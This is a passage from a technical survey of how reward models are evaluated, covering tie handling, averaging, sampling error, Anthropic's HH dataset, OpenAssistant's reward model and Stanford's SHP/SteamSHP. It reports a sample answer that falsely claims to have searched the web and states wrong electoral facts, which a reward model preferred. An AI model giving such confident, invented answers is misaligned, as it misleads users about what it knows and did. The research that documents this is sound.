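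As evidence, he counted the citations in up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to other work on reward models or reinforcement learning. He identified each field's papers by keywords such as "metric" and "reward" in titles and abstracts, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern held every year.

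Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the harder translation pairs of a multilingual reward model benchmark. It scored 86% on English to Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o. On English to German it scored 68%, against 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters. CometKiwi did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, where GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%. Averaged over the four directions, it scored about four points lower than GPT-4o. The experiment shows that the benchmark's designers should have included a translation metric as a baseline, because CometKiwi was competitive on half the task at a tiny fraction of the size.

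A second experiment used human judgements of whether a summary was supported by its source article. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with those judgements, and the best prompted language model reached 0.50. The language models were generative judges, so the results provide little evidence about scalar reward models.

The most useful distinction from translation research is between segment-level and system-level tests. Segment-level tests compare individual outputs, such as two translations of one sentence. System-level tests compare whole systems, each scored by its average over many outputs. Errors on single outputs tend to cancel out in the averages, so a metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable on any given sentence. Frick and colleagues report both kinds of test for reward models. They measure accuracy on pairs of answers, and they use Spearman and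 Kendall correlations to compare rankings of 20 chatbots. A Spearman correlation of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was ranked.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning work on individual answers, so segment-level results matter more for them than system-level results. Gehrmann classes RewardBench 2 as closer to a system-level test, which is odd because the model chooses among answers to a single prompt. His criticism that such benchmarks report accuracy but not calibration is more convincing.

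### Ties and near-ties

People often find two answers equally good. Frick and colleagues leave out these votes when calculating accuracy, which is common and reasonable because a model that must pick one answer can't be right about a tie. But leaving out ties removes the hardest cases, and it can raise accuracy without any change to the models. If people had judged D and E equal in the example, nine pairs would remain, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 89% for Model 1 and from 70% to 78% for Model 2.

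Near-ties have the same effect. If a model ranks 85% of 600 clear pairs correctly and 55% of 400 close ones, its accuracy is 73% on all the pairs, but 85% if the test's designers drop the close ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the rule for selecting pairs. People's disagreement on close pairs also limits how high any model can score.

The gain from dropping close pairs depends on how many there are. *SESSE* (2026) breaks a judgement into several smaller votes, which sometimes tie. On RewardBench, an ordinary judge using Gemini Flash Lite was right 88.0% of the time on pairs where the votes favoured one answer and 67.9% of the time on tied pairs. Only 2.6% of pairs were tied, so dropping them would have raised the judge's accuracy by just half a percentage point.

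Models can produce ties too. Scalar reward models rarely do, because their scores have many decimal places, but an LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 often does. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts any tie for first place as an error, which is strict because picking at random among the tied answers would sometimes be right.

Translation researchers used four versions of tau in their shared task between 2010 and 2022, which differ mainly in how they treat ties. Deutsch and colleagues show that the choice of version can greatly change a metric's rank. In the English-German data from 2022, human scores were tied for 53% of pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors. GEMBA-GPT-4, a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a grade, gave tied scores to 70% of pairs. It ranked first of 18 metrics under one version of tau and fifteenth under another, which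 counts a metric's ties as errors.

They propose counting a pair as correct if the metric ranks it in the same order as people do, or if both give a tie. Metrics with finely graded scores would then get every human tie wrong, so a procedure called tie calibration searches for a threshold and treats any smaller difference in scores as a tie. Had Model 1 scored E at −1.9 instead of −1, a threshold of 0.5 would turn E and D into a tie, which is correct if people see them as equal. The best threshold doesn't always carry over to new data. For Chinese-English, it changed markedly between 2021 and 2022, possibly because the share of human ties rose from 23% to 41%.

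### Averaging within prompts and pooling across them

Researchers can calculate a measure of agreement for each prompt and average the results, or pool the answers to all prompts and calculate it once. The choice matters a lot for reward models, because their training doesn't set a common score level across prompts.

Suppose people rate three answers to an easy question 9, 8 and 7, and three answers to a hard one 3, 2 and 1. A reward model scores the first three −1, −2 and −3 and the others 6, 5 and 4. The order within each prompt is perfect, so tau is 1. Pooling all six answers gives 15 pairs. The model gets all nine pairs between prompts wrong, so tau falls to −0.2. Pooling can also inflate a result. A model that scores every answer to the easy question above every answer to the hard one, but orders the answers to each prompt at random, gets all nine cross-prompt pairs right and, on average,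 three of the other six. Its pooled accuracy averages 80%, but it is no better than random choice for best-of-n.

Averaging correlations within prompts can favour metrics that give tied scores. If a metric gives every answer to a prompt the same score, most correlation measures are undefined, and software usually leaves that prompt out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues raised one metric's correlation by rounding its scores into a few coarse grades, which removed difficult sentences from the test. In the 2022 results, a metric called MaTESe had a higher correlation than Metric-X, 0.281 to 0.270, but its figure covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X's correlation was higher, at 0.296.

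Even when every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, measured accuracy depends on how the prompts are weighted. A prompt with nine answers gives 36 pairs, and one with four gives six. If a model ranks 27 of the 36 pairs and three of the six correctly, its accuracy is 71% over all pairs but 63% averaged over the two prompts.

An average across subject areas can also give equal weight to each pair or to each area. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a reward model trained on the Stanford Human Preferences set and Anthropic's helpfulness data, has a published accuracy of 72.0% "across all domains". The simple mean of its 19 listed domain accuracies is 73.7%, so the 72.0% apparently gives every pair equal weight.

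### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for an accuracy p on n independent items:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For SteamSHP-Large's 72.0% on 18,621 pairs, the standard error is 0.33 percentage points. The 1.7-point gap between the two ways of averaging is five times as large. For a model that gets 50% on 160 prompts, the standard error is 4.0 points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 42% to 58%. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, and three of the leading models got 48.8%, 50.0% and 50.6% on it. These scores correspond to 78, 80 and 81 prompts, and the differences are too small to show which model is better.

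The interval is only a rough approximation on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of calculation for fewer than a few hundred items. For example, a model that got all 160 prompts right would have a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it could never make a mistake.

The formula also assumes independent items, and pairs that share an answer aren't independent. If a reward model scores answer A far too low, it can misrank up to four of the ten pairs in the example. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,000 pairs from 100 prompts with five answers each, and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the standard error for an accuracy of 72% rises from 1.4 points to 2.4. Miller's clustered standard errors estimate this effect from the data. On a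 reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as standard errors that assume independence. The standard error of 0.33 points for SteamSHP-Large is also too small if many of its test pairs come from the same Reddit posts.

Testing two models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. For two models scoring near 50% on 160 prompts, the standard error of the gap between them is 5.6 points if their results are treated as independent. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation reduces it to 4.0 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

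## Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, 2022

Anthropic gathered its comparisons to train a chatbot. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected the data, what reward models (which they call preference models) learned from it, and how often those models agreed with people. Researchers usually call the dataset HH. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report that by October 2026 it had more than 28,000 downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that developers had trained over 500 public reward models on it.

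### How the comparisons were made

The judges were US crowdworkers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and freelancers from Upwork. A worker typed a message, read two answers from a language model, usually with 52 billion parameters, and picked one. The conversation then continued from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so many pairs in the dataset share most of their text and aren't independent.

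The task had two versions. In one, workers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to make the system misbehave (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful answer. That answer counts as the rejected one in training.

Bai and colleagues came to regret continuing each red-teaming conversation from the worse answer. This tended to make the conversations worse as they went along, and it left the data with few examples of a good reply to someone with bad intentions. They had hoped for a model that could explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", but models trained on the data mostly learned what to avoid.

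Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers, though it did tell them that lying isn't helpful. In one example from the longer instructions, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. An exact price is a terrible answer, because the model can't know it. Declining to help is good, and admitting the lack of live data while offering a rough estimate is better. But Anthropic didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

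Anthropic chose its regular workers by their writing. It looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those who wrote varied, sophisticated conversations, guessing that they would also be good judges. It didn't select for agreement with other judges. It had tried having workers review each other's conversations, but this failed, partly because people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores. About 30 regular workers got the priority tasks, while a larger group mainly did red-teaming, so the helpfulness labels probably reflect the taste of a few dozen people.

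Training did not use the strength of workers' preferences, but Anthropic discarded the comparisons where the preference was weakest. Accuracies on HH are therefore somewhat higher than they would be with those comparisons included.

The data came in three tranches, each with better answers than the one before.

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
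| Base | A model trained to act as if it had just read some example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n, usually with n = 16, using a reward model trained on the base tranche | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In the online tranche, Upwork freelancers could also edit an answer. The dataset pairs each edited answer with the original, on the assumption that the edit was better. These pairs make up less than a tenth of the tranche. Most of the published experiments use only the first two tranches, which Bai and colleagues call the static data.

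### Training, and what more data or a larger model buys

Anthropic trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. They have a scalar head and use the Bradley-Terry loss. Training had three stages, each with one pass through the data to limit overfitting. The first stage was ordinary language modelling, and the last used the helpful and harmless (HH) comparisons.

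The middle stage used judgements people had already made on websites. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had prepared 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked mainly by votes, and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by upvotes. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the text after the edit ranked above the text before it.

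This stage helped more when the models didn't learn the rankings directly. Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair with two new pairs, one ranking the better text labelled "good" above the same text labelled "bad", and the other ranking the worse text labelled "bad" above the same text labelled "good". They argue that a model trained on rankings learns strong preferences, which it then has to unlearn when it is trained on a new dataset. The stage made the most difference when the final dataset had fewer than about 10,000 pairs. HH is more than ten times that size, so the stage probably mattered less here.

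Anthropic also added a special token to the end of every text and took the score from that token, which improved accuracy. Without it, the model has no marker showing that the answer is finished, and one or two more words can reverse a sentence's meaning.

For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, accuracy on held-out pairs roughly followed this formula, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

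accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If the logarithms are natural, then with 80,000 comparisons a 52-billion-parameter model gets 71.5% and a 13-million-parameter model gets 65.7%, so making the model 4,000 times larger adds less than six points. Doubling the data adds one point, and doubling the parameters adds half a point. Reaching 80% with the largest model would take about 280 times as much data, or more than 22 million comparisons, if the trend continued that far. It may well not, because people disagree about the labels, and this limits the accuracy any model can reach.

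The trend was less regular for models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. It did not hold on OpenAI's summary comparisons, where behaviour changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. Accuracy was slightly higher for pairs from the first exchange of a conversation and nearly constant for later ones.

### Telling good answers from better ones

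Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on all three tranches and tested it on held-out pairs from each. Its accuracy was 74% on the base pairs, 70% on the rejection-sampling pairs and 67% on the online pairs. An accuracy reported "on HH" therefore depends on the mix of tranches in the test set.

Anthropic's researchers found the same pattern in the static data when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They give three possible reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Models make the most mistakes on pairs with small margins, so this last effect would lower accuracy even if the model judged excellent answers as well as mediocre ones. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show how much worse the model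 is at judging excellent answers.

The reward models could still rank good answers to some extent. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had a reward model pick the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers, and crowdworkers preferred the answers picked from larger sets. To avoid cherry-picking many of the sample answers in the paper, Anthropic generated 17 answers to a prompt and published the one that its reward model ranked in the middle.

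### Calibration and the Elo scale

To test calibration, Bai and colleagues set aside 35% of the static data, or roughly 49,000 pairs, and plotted accuracy against the score margin. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, accuracy stayed very close to the Bradley-Terry probability for each margin. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right a little more often than their margins implied.

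Because the scores behaved like log-odds, Anthropic could convert them into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A player with a lead of d Elo points is expected to win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). For this to equal the probability implied by a margin of m, exp(m) must equal 10^(d/400), and so

d = 400m / ln 10 ≈ 174m

One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. With a lead of 100 points, or 0.58 units of reward, people are expected to prefer the higher-rated side 64% of the time.

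This conversion let the researchers compare the reward model's scores with people's choices on answers it hadn't been trained on. They saved copies of a chatbot during reinforcement learning and calculated two Elo ratings for each, one from the reward model's scores and one from crowdworkers' choices. The ratings based on the scores rose much more than those based on the crowdworkers' choices.

A good part of the gap between the reward model's predictions and the crowdworkers' judgements came from differences in the conversations. The reward model had scored single replies at the end of dialogues written by other models, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the new chatbots from the start. The Bradley-Terry model also requires preference margins to add up. If people's preferences don't add up this way, the predicted difference between an early and a late copy of a chatbot can be too large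 even when the smaller margins are well calibrated. But the gap hardly changed when Bai and colleagues ignored the size of the margins and counted only which answer the reward model scored higher. The reward model also ranked some answers wrongly, although the same kind of model had looked well calibrated on held-out pairs.

### Helpful against harmless

Anthropic also varied the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%, while keeping the total at 42,000 pairs. A reward model trained entirely on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, because it had learned a preference that the other dataset reverses. For example, a refusal is usually a poor answer to an ordinary question but a good one to a request for help with a bank robbery.

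Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both, and the larger ones did so more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model in effect first classifies the request and then scores the answers accordingly. Large reward models trained on HH and OpenAI's summary comparisons together did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

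Tanwar and Atanasova repeated the experiment in 2026 with 54 small reward models built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and tested them on pairs from newer benchmarks. These are some of the average accuracies:

| What the right choice requires | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
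| Answering a harmless request that sounds dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Preferring the better of two ordinary answers | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Rejecting an answer that only looks helpful | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The mixed models ranked responses to dangerous requests less accurately than chance. Anthropic's results suggest that larger models would do better, so this figure is weak evidence of how a reward model with billions of parameters would perform.

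In the second-to-last row, the harmlessness models scored the worse of two ordinary answers higher about five times in six, so they seem to give lower scores to helpful-looking answers in general. That tendency produces the right ranking when the helpful-looking answer is misleading. It is a simpler explanation for results like those in the last row than Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading answers.

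They also looked inside the networks and found that about half of the units most active on helpfulness data in one model were among the most active on harmlessness data in the other. Switching off these shared units, which are less than 5% of the total, lowered the mixed models' scores by 10 points on the safety tasks and 4.4 on the others. Switching off the units specific to either kind of data lowered scores by about one point or less. When the researchers copied in the shared units' activity from the helpfulness and harmlessness models in turn, the effects tended to go in opposite directions on the safety tasks and showed almost no pattern on the others.

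### Checks against other judges

Held-out accuracy only measures how well a reward model predicts the crowdworkers' choices. To see whether other people would make the same choices, Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 test-set pairs themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with the agreement in similar OpenAI projects.

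On the same pairs, the reward models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, as expected, since they had been trained to predict crowdworkers' choices. The largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The sample of 320 pairs is too small to show that this model had averaged away individual workers' errors and was closer to the researchers' idea of a good answer. With that many pairs, the 95% interval around 63% runs from about 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

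The HHH evaluation, named after "helpful, honest and harmless", was a more independent test. Askell and colleagues had written it the year before, with about 50 comparisons for each of the three qualities and about 50 for everything else. Anthropic's reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. Google researchers had reported that people scored 75% on average.

The correct answers were those Anthropic's staff had intended, so the reward model agreed with the staff more often than the average human participant did. This does not necessarily mean it had better judgement than people. The workers who supplied its training data had also followed Anthropic's instructions. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is around five points either way, too small to account for the difference.

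The model's most confident mistakes had a common pattern. In three comparisons it strongly preferred the wrong answer, and each time the right answer admitted ignorance while the wrong one was fluent, thorough and misleading. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. The intended answer apologised for not knowing and suggested Google. The other claimed to have searched the web and gave a confident account in which there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of their votes. (There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.)

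Bai and colleagues point out that Anthropic's staff wrote the misleading answer, whereas the reward model was trained only on text written by language models. That may be part of the reason. But the crowdworkers rarely checked facts and often rewarded invented links, so the model may have learned their habits. In that case, adding text written by people to the training data wouldn't help unless someone also checked the facts.

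The test question has a weakness that Askell and colleagues acknowledge for the whole honesty category. The evaluation ignores what the speaker knows, but whether "I don't know" is honest depends on that. A chatbot that could explain the electoral college correctly would be neither honest nor helpful if it claimed ignorance.

### An open reward model trained on the data

Anthropic never released its 52-billion-parameter reward model, but others could train their own on the data. One of the best known is *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. It adds a scalar head to DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model with roughly 400 million parameters. DeBERTa reads text in both directions, so the head can take its input from the first token instead of the last.

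An earlier version makes it possible to see what the Anthropic data added. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023), from January of that year, lists three training sets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, comparisons of answers from WebGPT (an OpenAI model that searched the web), and a synthetic set. OpenAssistant uploaded the second version on 1 February with HH added to the list. The model card gives these accuracies on held-out data:

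| Test data | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 55.62% | 69.25% |
| OpenAI summaries | 72.23% | 71.47% |
| WebGPT answers | 61.13% | 61.57% |
| Synthetic | 99.94% | 99.88% |

The first version was only a little better than chance on HH, even though it ranked summaries about as well as its successor. Training on preferences about summaries evidently does little to help a model predict preferences in conversation. Adding HH to the training data raised accuracy on HH by almost 14 points and changed the other results by less than one point. According to the model card, some surface pattern in the synthetic data probably gives the better answer away, so the near-perfect scores on that data are not good evidence of the model's accuracy.

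Anthropic's formula predicts an accuracy of about 68% for a model of this size trained on 80,000 comparisons, close to the 69.25% on the model card. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula describes a different kind of network trained only on helpfulness data.

Results from text alone have changed little since. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH, and none reached an ROC AUC of 0.74. When they also gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity score, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best result rose to 0.84. The size of the gain is surprising, because all four features are calculated from text the models had already read. The experiment is worth repeating before concluding that HH is easier than it looked.

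Some researchers use OpenAssistant's model as a judge. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) uses it to compare four versions of a small language model, and describes it as a reliable tool for measuring both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the model ranks about three in ten HH pairs wrongly, and averaging over many answers would not remove a consistent bias, such as scoring confident prose too highly. The model also gives only one number per answer, so a low score could mean that the answer was unhelpful or that it was harmful. The labels in the two halves of HH often differ on which of those is worse.

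## Stanford Human Preferences and SteamSHP, 2022 to 2023

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford took existing preferences from Reddit users' votes on each other's comments, whereas Anthropic paid people to compare answers. Their Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Each example has a post that asks a question and two comments that reply directly to it.

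### Working out a preference from votes

A comment's score on Reddit is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. A higher score doesn't always mean that readers preferred the comment, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. ELI5, an older dataset of Reddit questions and answers, includes the scores but not the posting times, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a comment scored higher because readers preferred it or because it was posted earlier.

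SHP uses both the scores and the posting times of comments. If comment A was posted after comment B and still has a higher score, A did better despite the shorter exposure, so the dataset marks A as chosen. If A was posted first, its lead may come from exposure alone, so the researchers left the pair out.

The dataset's documentation contradicts itself on which comment came first. According to its list of selection rules, the preferred comment appeared "no later than" the other one. This must be a mistake, because the introduction gives the opposite order, and the field recording how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared is never negative for any pair.

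In one example from a cooking forum, someone was tired of using tweezers to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. The preferred comment suggests an enzyme called Pectinex, while the other explains that raspberry stains on a dress will fade. In *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's larger version of the dataset, the preferred comment is listed as posted two seconds after the other, with a score of 340 against 166.

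Under SHP's labelling rule, the chosen comment is almost always the later one, so any wording that suggests a comment came late helps predict the label. A comment that begins "as others have said" probably came late, and a reward model could learn to favour that phrase even if it doesn't improve the answer. Stanford doesn't report checking for this.

### Forums, filters and splits

The researchers chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask questions, readers value helpful answers, and the answers have some objective basis. The engineering forum supplies 62,888 pairs and the social science forum 3,041, while the cooking and baking forums together make up a quarter of the dataset.

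Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a forum's 1,000 top posts, so the team also searched for 25 posts similar to each of those. They kept unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and comments with a score of at least 2. They excluded adult content, and comments by moderators, deleted accounts or the person who asked the question.

Stanford Human Preferences includes no more than 50 comments per post, to keep a few popular threads from dominating, since even 50 comments can produce up to 1,225 pairs. The dataset divides posts, rather than pairs, into 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. The same comment can appear in many pairs, so if the pairs were split instead, a model could recognise a popular comment from its training data.

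People wrote the answers in SHP, whereas language models wrote those in Anthropic's HH data. Each SHP label reflects the votes of many readers rather than one worker's choice. SHP has single questions and replies instead of conversations, and it covers only helpfulness. Stanford describes the two datasets as complementary and refers anyone who wants to reduce harm to HH. SHP's disadvantage for training a chatbot is that the reward model will have to score machine-written text, which SHP doesn't contain.

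### The score ratio

Each pair also has a score ratio, the preferred comment's score divided by the other's. For the raspberry comments it is 340/166, or about 2.05. Because pairs with similar scores are harder to predict, Stanford recommends plotting accuracy against the score ratio instead of reporting one overall accuracy.

The team drew such a curve for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on data from the cooking forum. They also trained a second version using only pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and at most five pairs per post. This version was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and not meaningfully less accurate above that.

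It therefore did better even on pairs that were closer than any it had trained on. This is probably because a few votes can decide the label when two scores are nearly equal, so many of those labels are wrong. The limit of five pairs per post may also have helped by reducing overfitting. The experiment excluded close pairs and limited the pairs per post at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

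The ratio ignores how many votes lie behind it. In an example from SHP-2, an academic asks what to tell an author who wants to know whether they reviewed the author's paper. The two answers scored 5 and 2, a ratio of 2.5. That is higher than the ratio for the raspberry comments, which had hundreds of votes. *VPO* (2024), a method for training language models on preferences, replaces the fixed label with a Bayesian estimate of the probability that people prefer each answer, based on both vote counts. A simple estimate of this kind adds one imaginary vote to each side:

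P(first preferred) = (v₁ + 1) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2)

Treating the scores as vote counts, this gives 6/9 for the academic's question and 341/508 for the raspberries, or 0.67 in both cases.

### How SteamSHP produces a score

The Stanford team trained two preference models, SteamSHP-Large with 780 million parameters and SteamSHP-XL with 3 billion. Both are versions of FLAN-T5, a text-to-text model from Google, and neither has a scalar head. SteamSHP's input is a post, two answers labelled A and B, and the question of which is better. Its output is a single letter, A or B, so it is a pairwise model, although people often use it as a reward model.

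To score a single answer, Stanford NLP recommends putting it in position A and only a full stop in position B. The score is the probability that the model writes "A".

In the team's example, a grocery service has delivered 50 pounds of limes instead of 5, and the customer has already given many of them away. One answer suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities. Compared with a full stop, it scores 0.86 from SteamSHP-Large and 0.82 from SteamSHP-XL. When the models compare it directly with another answer, "Lime marmalade lol", SteamSHP-Large picks the marmalade and SteamSHP-XL picks the freezing. The example doesn't include the marmalade's score against a full stop, which would need to be above 0.86 for SteamSHP-Large's two methods to agree.

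Almost all scores lie between 0.8 and 1, because nearly any answer beats an empty one. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters for anyone who uses the margins. Suppose two answers score 0.95 and 0.80. Their odds against the empty answer are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the model followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds for the first answer over the second would be 19/4, or 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. Using the raw score difference of 0.15 as the margin in the same formula would give only 54%. The logarithm of the odds is therefore the better score for reinforcement learning.

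SHP's pairs consist of real comments, so SteamSHP had little chance to learn how empty answers compare with real ones. Scoring every answer against an empty one therefore may not provide the fixed zero point that Bradley-Terry scores lack.

Scoring each answer separately works well for ranking. Compared with showing the model both answers at once, it lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for SteamSHP-Large and 0.6 for Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, but it takes far fewer runs to rank a large set of answers.

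### How accurate it is

The team trained both models on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data, but used only 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. They filtered SHP by the same rules as in the cooking experiment, and left out examples they couldn't shorten to 500 tokens. Training on fewer, clearer preferences worked better than training on all of them. The test set kept close pairs but left out long ones, which removed about a tenth of the data.

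| Test data | SteamSHP-Large | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Physics | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Engineering | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Baking | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Social science | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| HH helpfulness | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| All pairs | 72.0% | 72.8% |

The larger model has nearly four times as many parameters, and its overall accuracy is 0.75 percentage points higher. This difference is only about twice the standard error of either model's accuracy, so it is weak evidence that the larger model is better.

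The social science test is too small to establish much. SteamSHP-Large had its best result on that forum, but the larger model scored nine points lower. Their percentages are consistent with 107 and 95 correct out of 130 pairs. The 13-point gap between legal advice and baking is more reliable because it appears in both models and each of those forums has over 1,000 test pairs before the length limit. Bakers' votes may be harder to predict, or more of their pairs may just be close. Accuracy curves for each forum would help settle this.

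SteamSHP's 73.1% accuracy on HH is about what Anthropic's own final reward model achieved on the base tranche of its helpfulness data, which was the easiest tranche. SteamSHP's HH data appears to come from that tranche, because the number of available training examples implies that about 43,000 came from HH, which matches the tranche's size. Both SteamSHP models have the same accuracy to four decimal places on HH and on three of the forums, so someone may have copied a few figures from one model's documentation to the other's.

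### Usable information

The Stanford team asks people who use SHP to cite an earlier paper about how to measure a dataset's difficulty. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, start from the observation that encrypting a text doesn't remove any information from it, but makes the information useless to a model that can't decrypt it. They therefore measure how much information a given family of models, V, can extract from a text X about its label Y:

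usable information = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

Each H is the average −log₂ probability that a model gives to the correct label on held-out data. For the first term, the researchers train the model on labels with blank text, and for the second they include the text. The more usable information a dataset contains, the easier it is for that kind of model.

SHP assigns the two comments to positions A and B at random, so a model that sees no text can only guess, and the label's entropy, H(Y), is one bit. If the trained model assigns probability p to the correct label, the usable information in that pair is 1 + log₂ p. This is 0.85 bits when p is 0.9, zero when p is 0.5, and −2.32 bits when p is 0.1. A model that is right 72% of the time, and always 72% confident, extracts an average of 0.14 bits per pair, about a seventh of the one-bit maximum.

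The values for single examples can help find mistakes. When Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the sentences with the lowest values in a dataset of grammatical judgements, they found that some were mislabelled. The same method could flag doubtful pairs in SHP, but a person would still have to read them, because a very low value may mean either that luck decided the votes or that the model failed to recognise a good answer.

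### What votes don't measure

Reddit shows comment scores publicly, and people tend to upvote what others have upvoted. The Stanford researchers cite 2013 work by Muchnik and colleagues on this herding effect, and warn that reward models trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose if they voted independently. Accounting for posting times corrects for a comment's head start but not for herding, because a late comment that gets a few lucky votes can overtake a better one and then keep its lead. Herding also makes large vote counts less reliable, since the votes aren't independent judgements.

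Reddit votes don't measure factual accuracy. Most comments cite no sources, with exceptions such as the history forum, where moderators expect citations. A wrong answer can get more votes than a correct one if it convinces readers who don't know the subject.

Readers also vote for answers they enjoy. In *PERL*, a study of ways to train reward models with fewer computing resources, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to predict Reddit votes and reminded it that people upvote what is interesting and entertaining as well as what is helpful. For example, in the question about the anonymous review, the losing answer tells the academic that it is fine to admit to the review. The winning one recommends following the example of the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, who reviewed a paper by Einstein and apparently never told him.

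SHP's voters are Reddit users, who are disproportionately male and mostly come from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The dataset does not record who voted, so nobody can reweight the votes to represent other groups.

### Reward models with a score for each answer

Sidahmed and colleagues at Google achieved higher accuracy on SHP than SteamSHP's 72%. They trained reward models from two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on SHP alone, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a separate score for each answer, and reached 81.6% and 82.0%. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small additions to it, the larger model reached 82.6% while training about 0.005% as many parameters and using half the memory.

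The difference between 82.0% and 82.6% is probably noise. The Google team's accuracies on Anthropic's harmlessness data all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 512, which suggests a test of 512 pairs. If the SHP test was the same size, its margin of error is more than three points. The ten-point lead over SteamSHP is too large to be noise. PaLM 2 may be a better starting model, and the team tried many training settings and reported the best. Unless their test pairs were easier, the comments contain a good deal of information about the votes, which SteamSHP did not capture.

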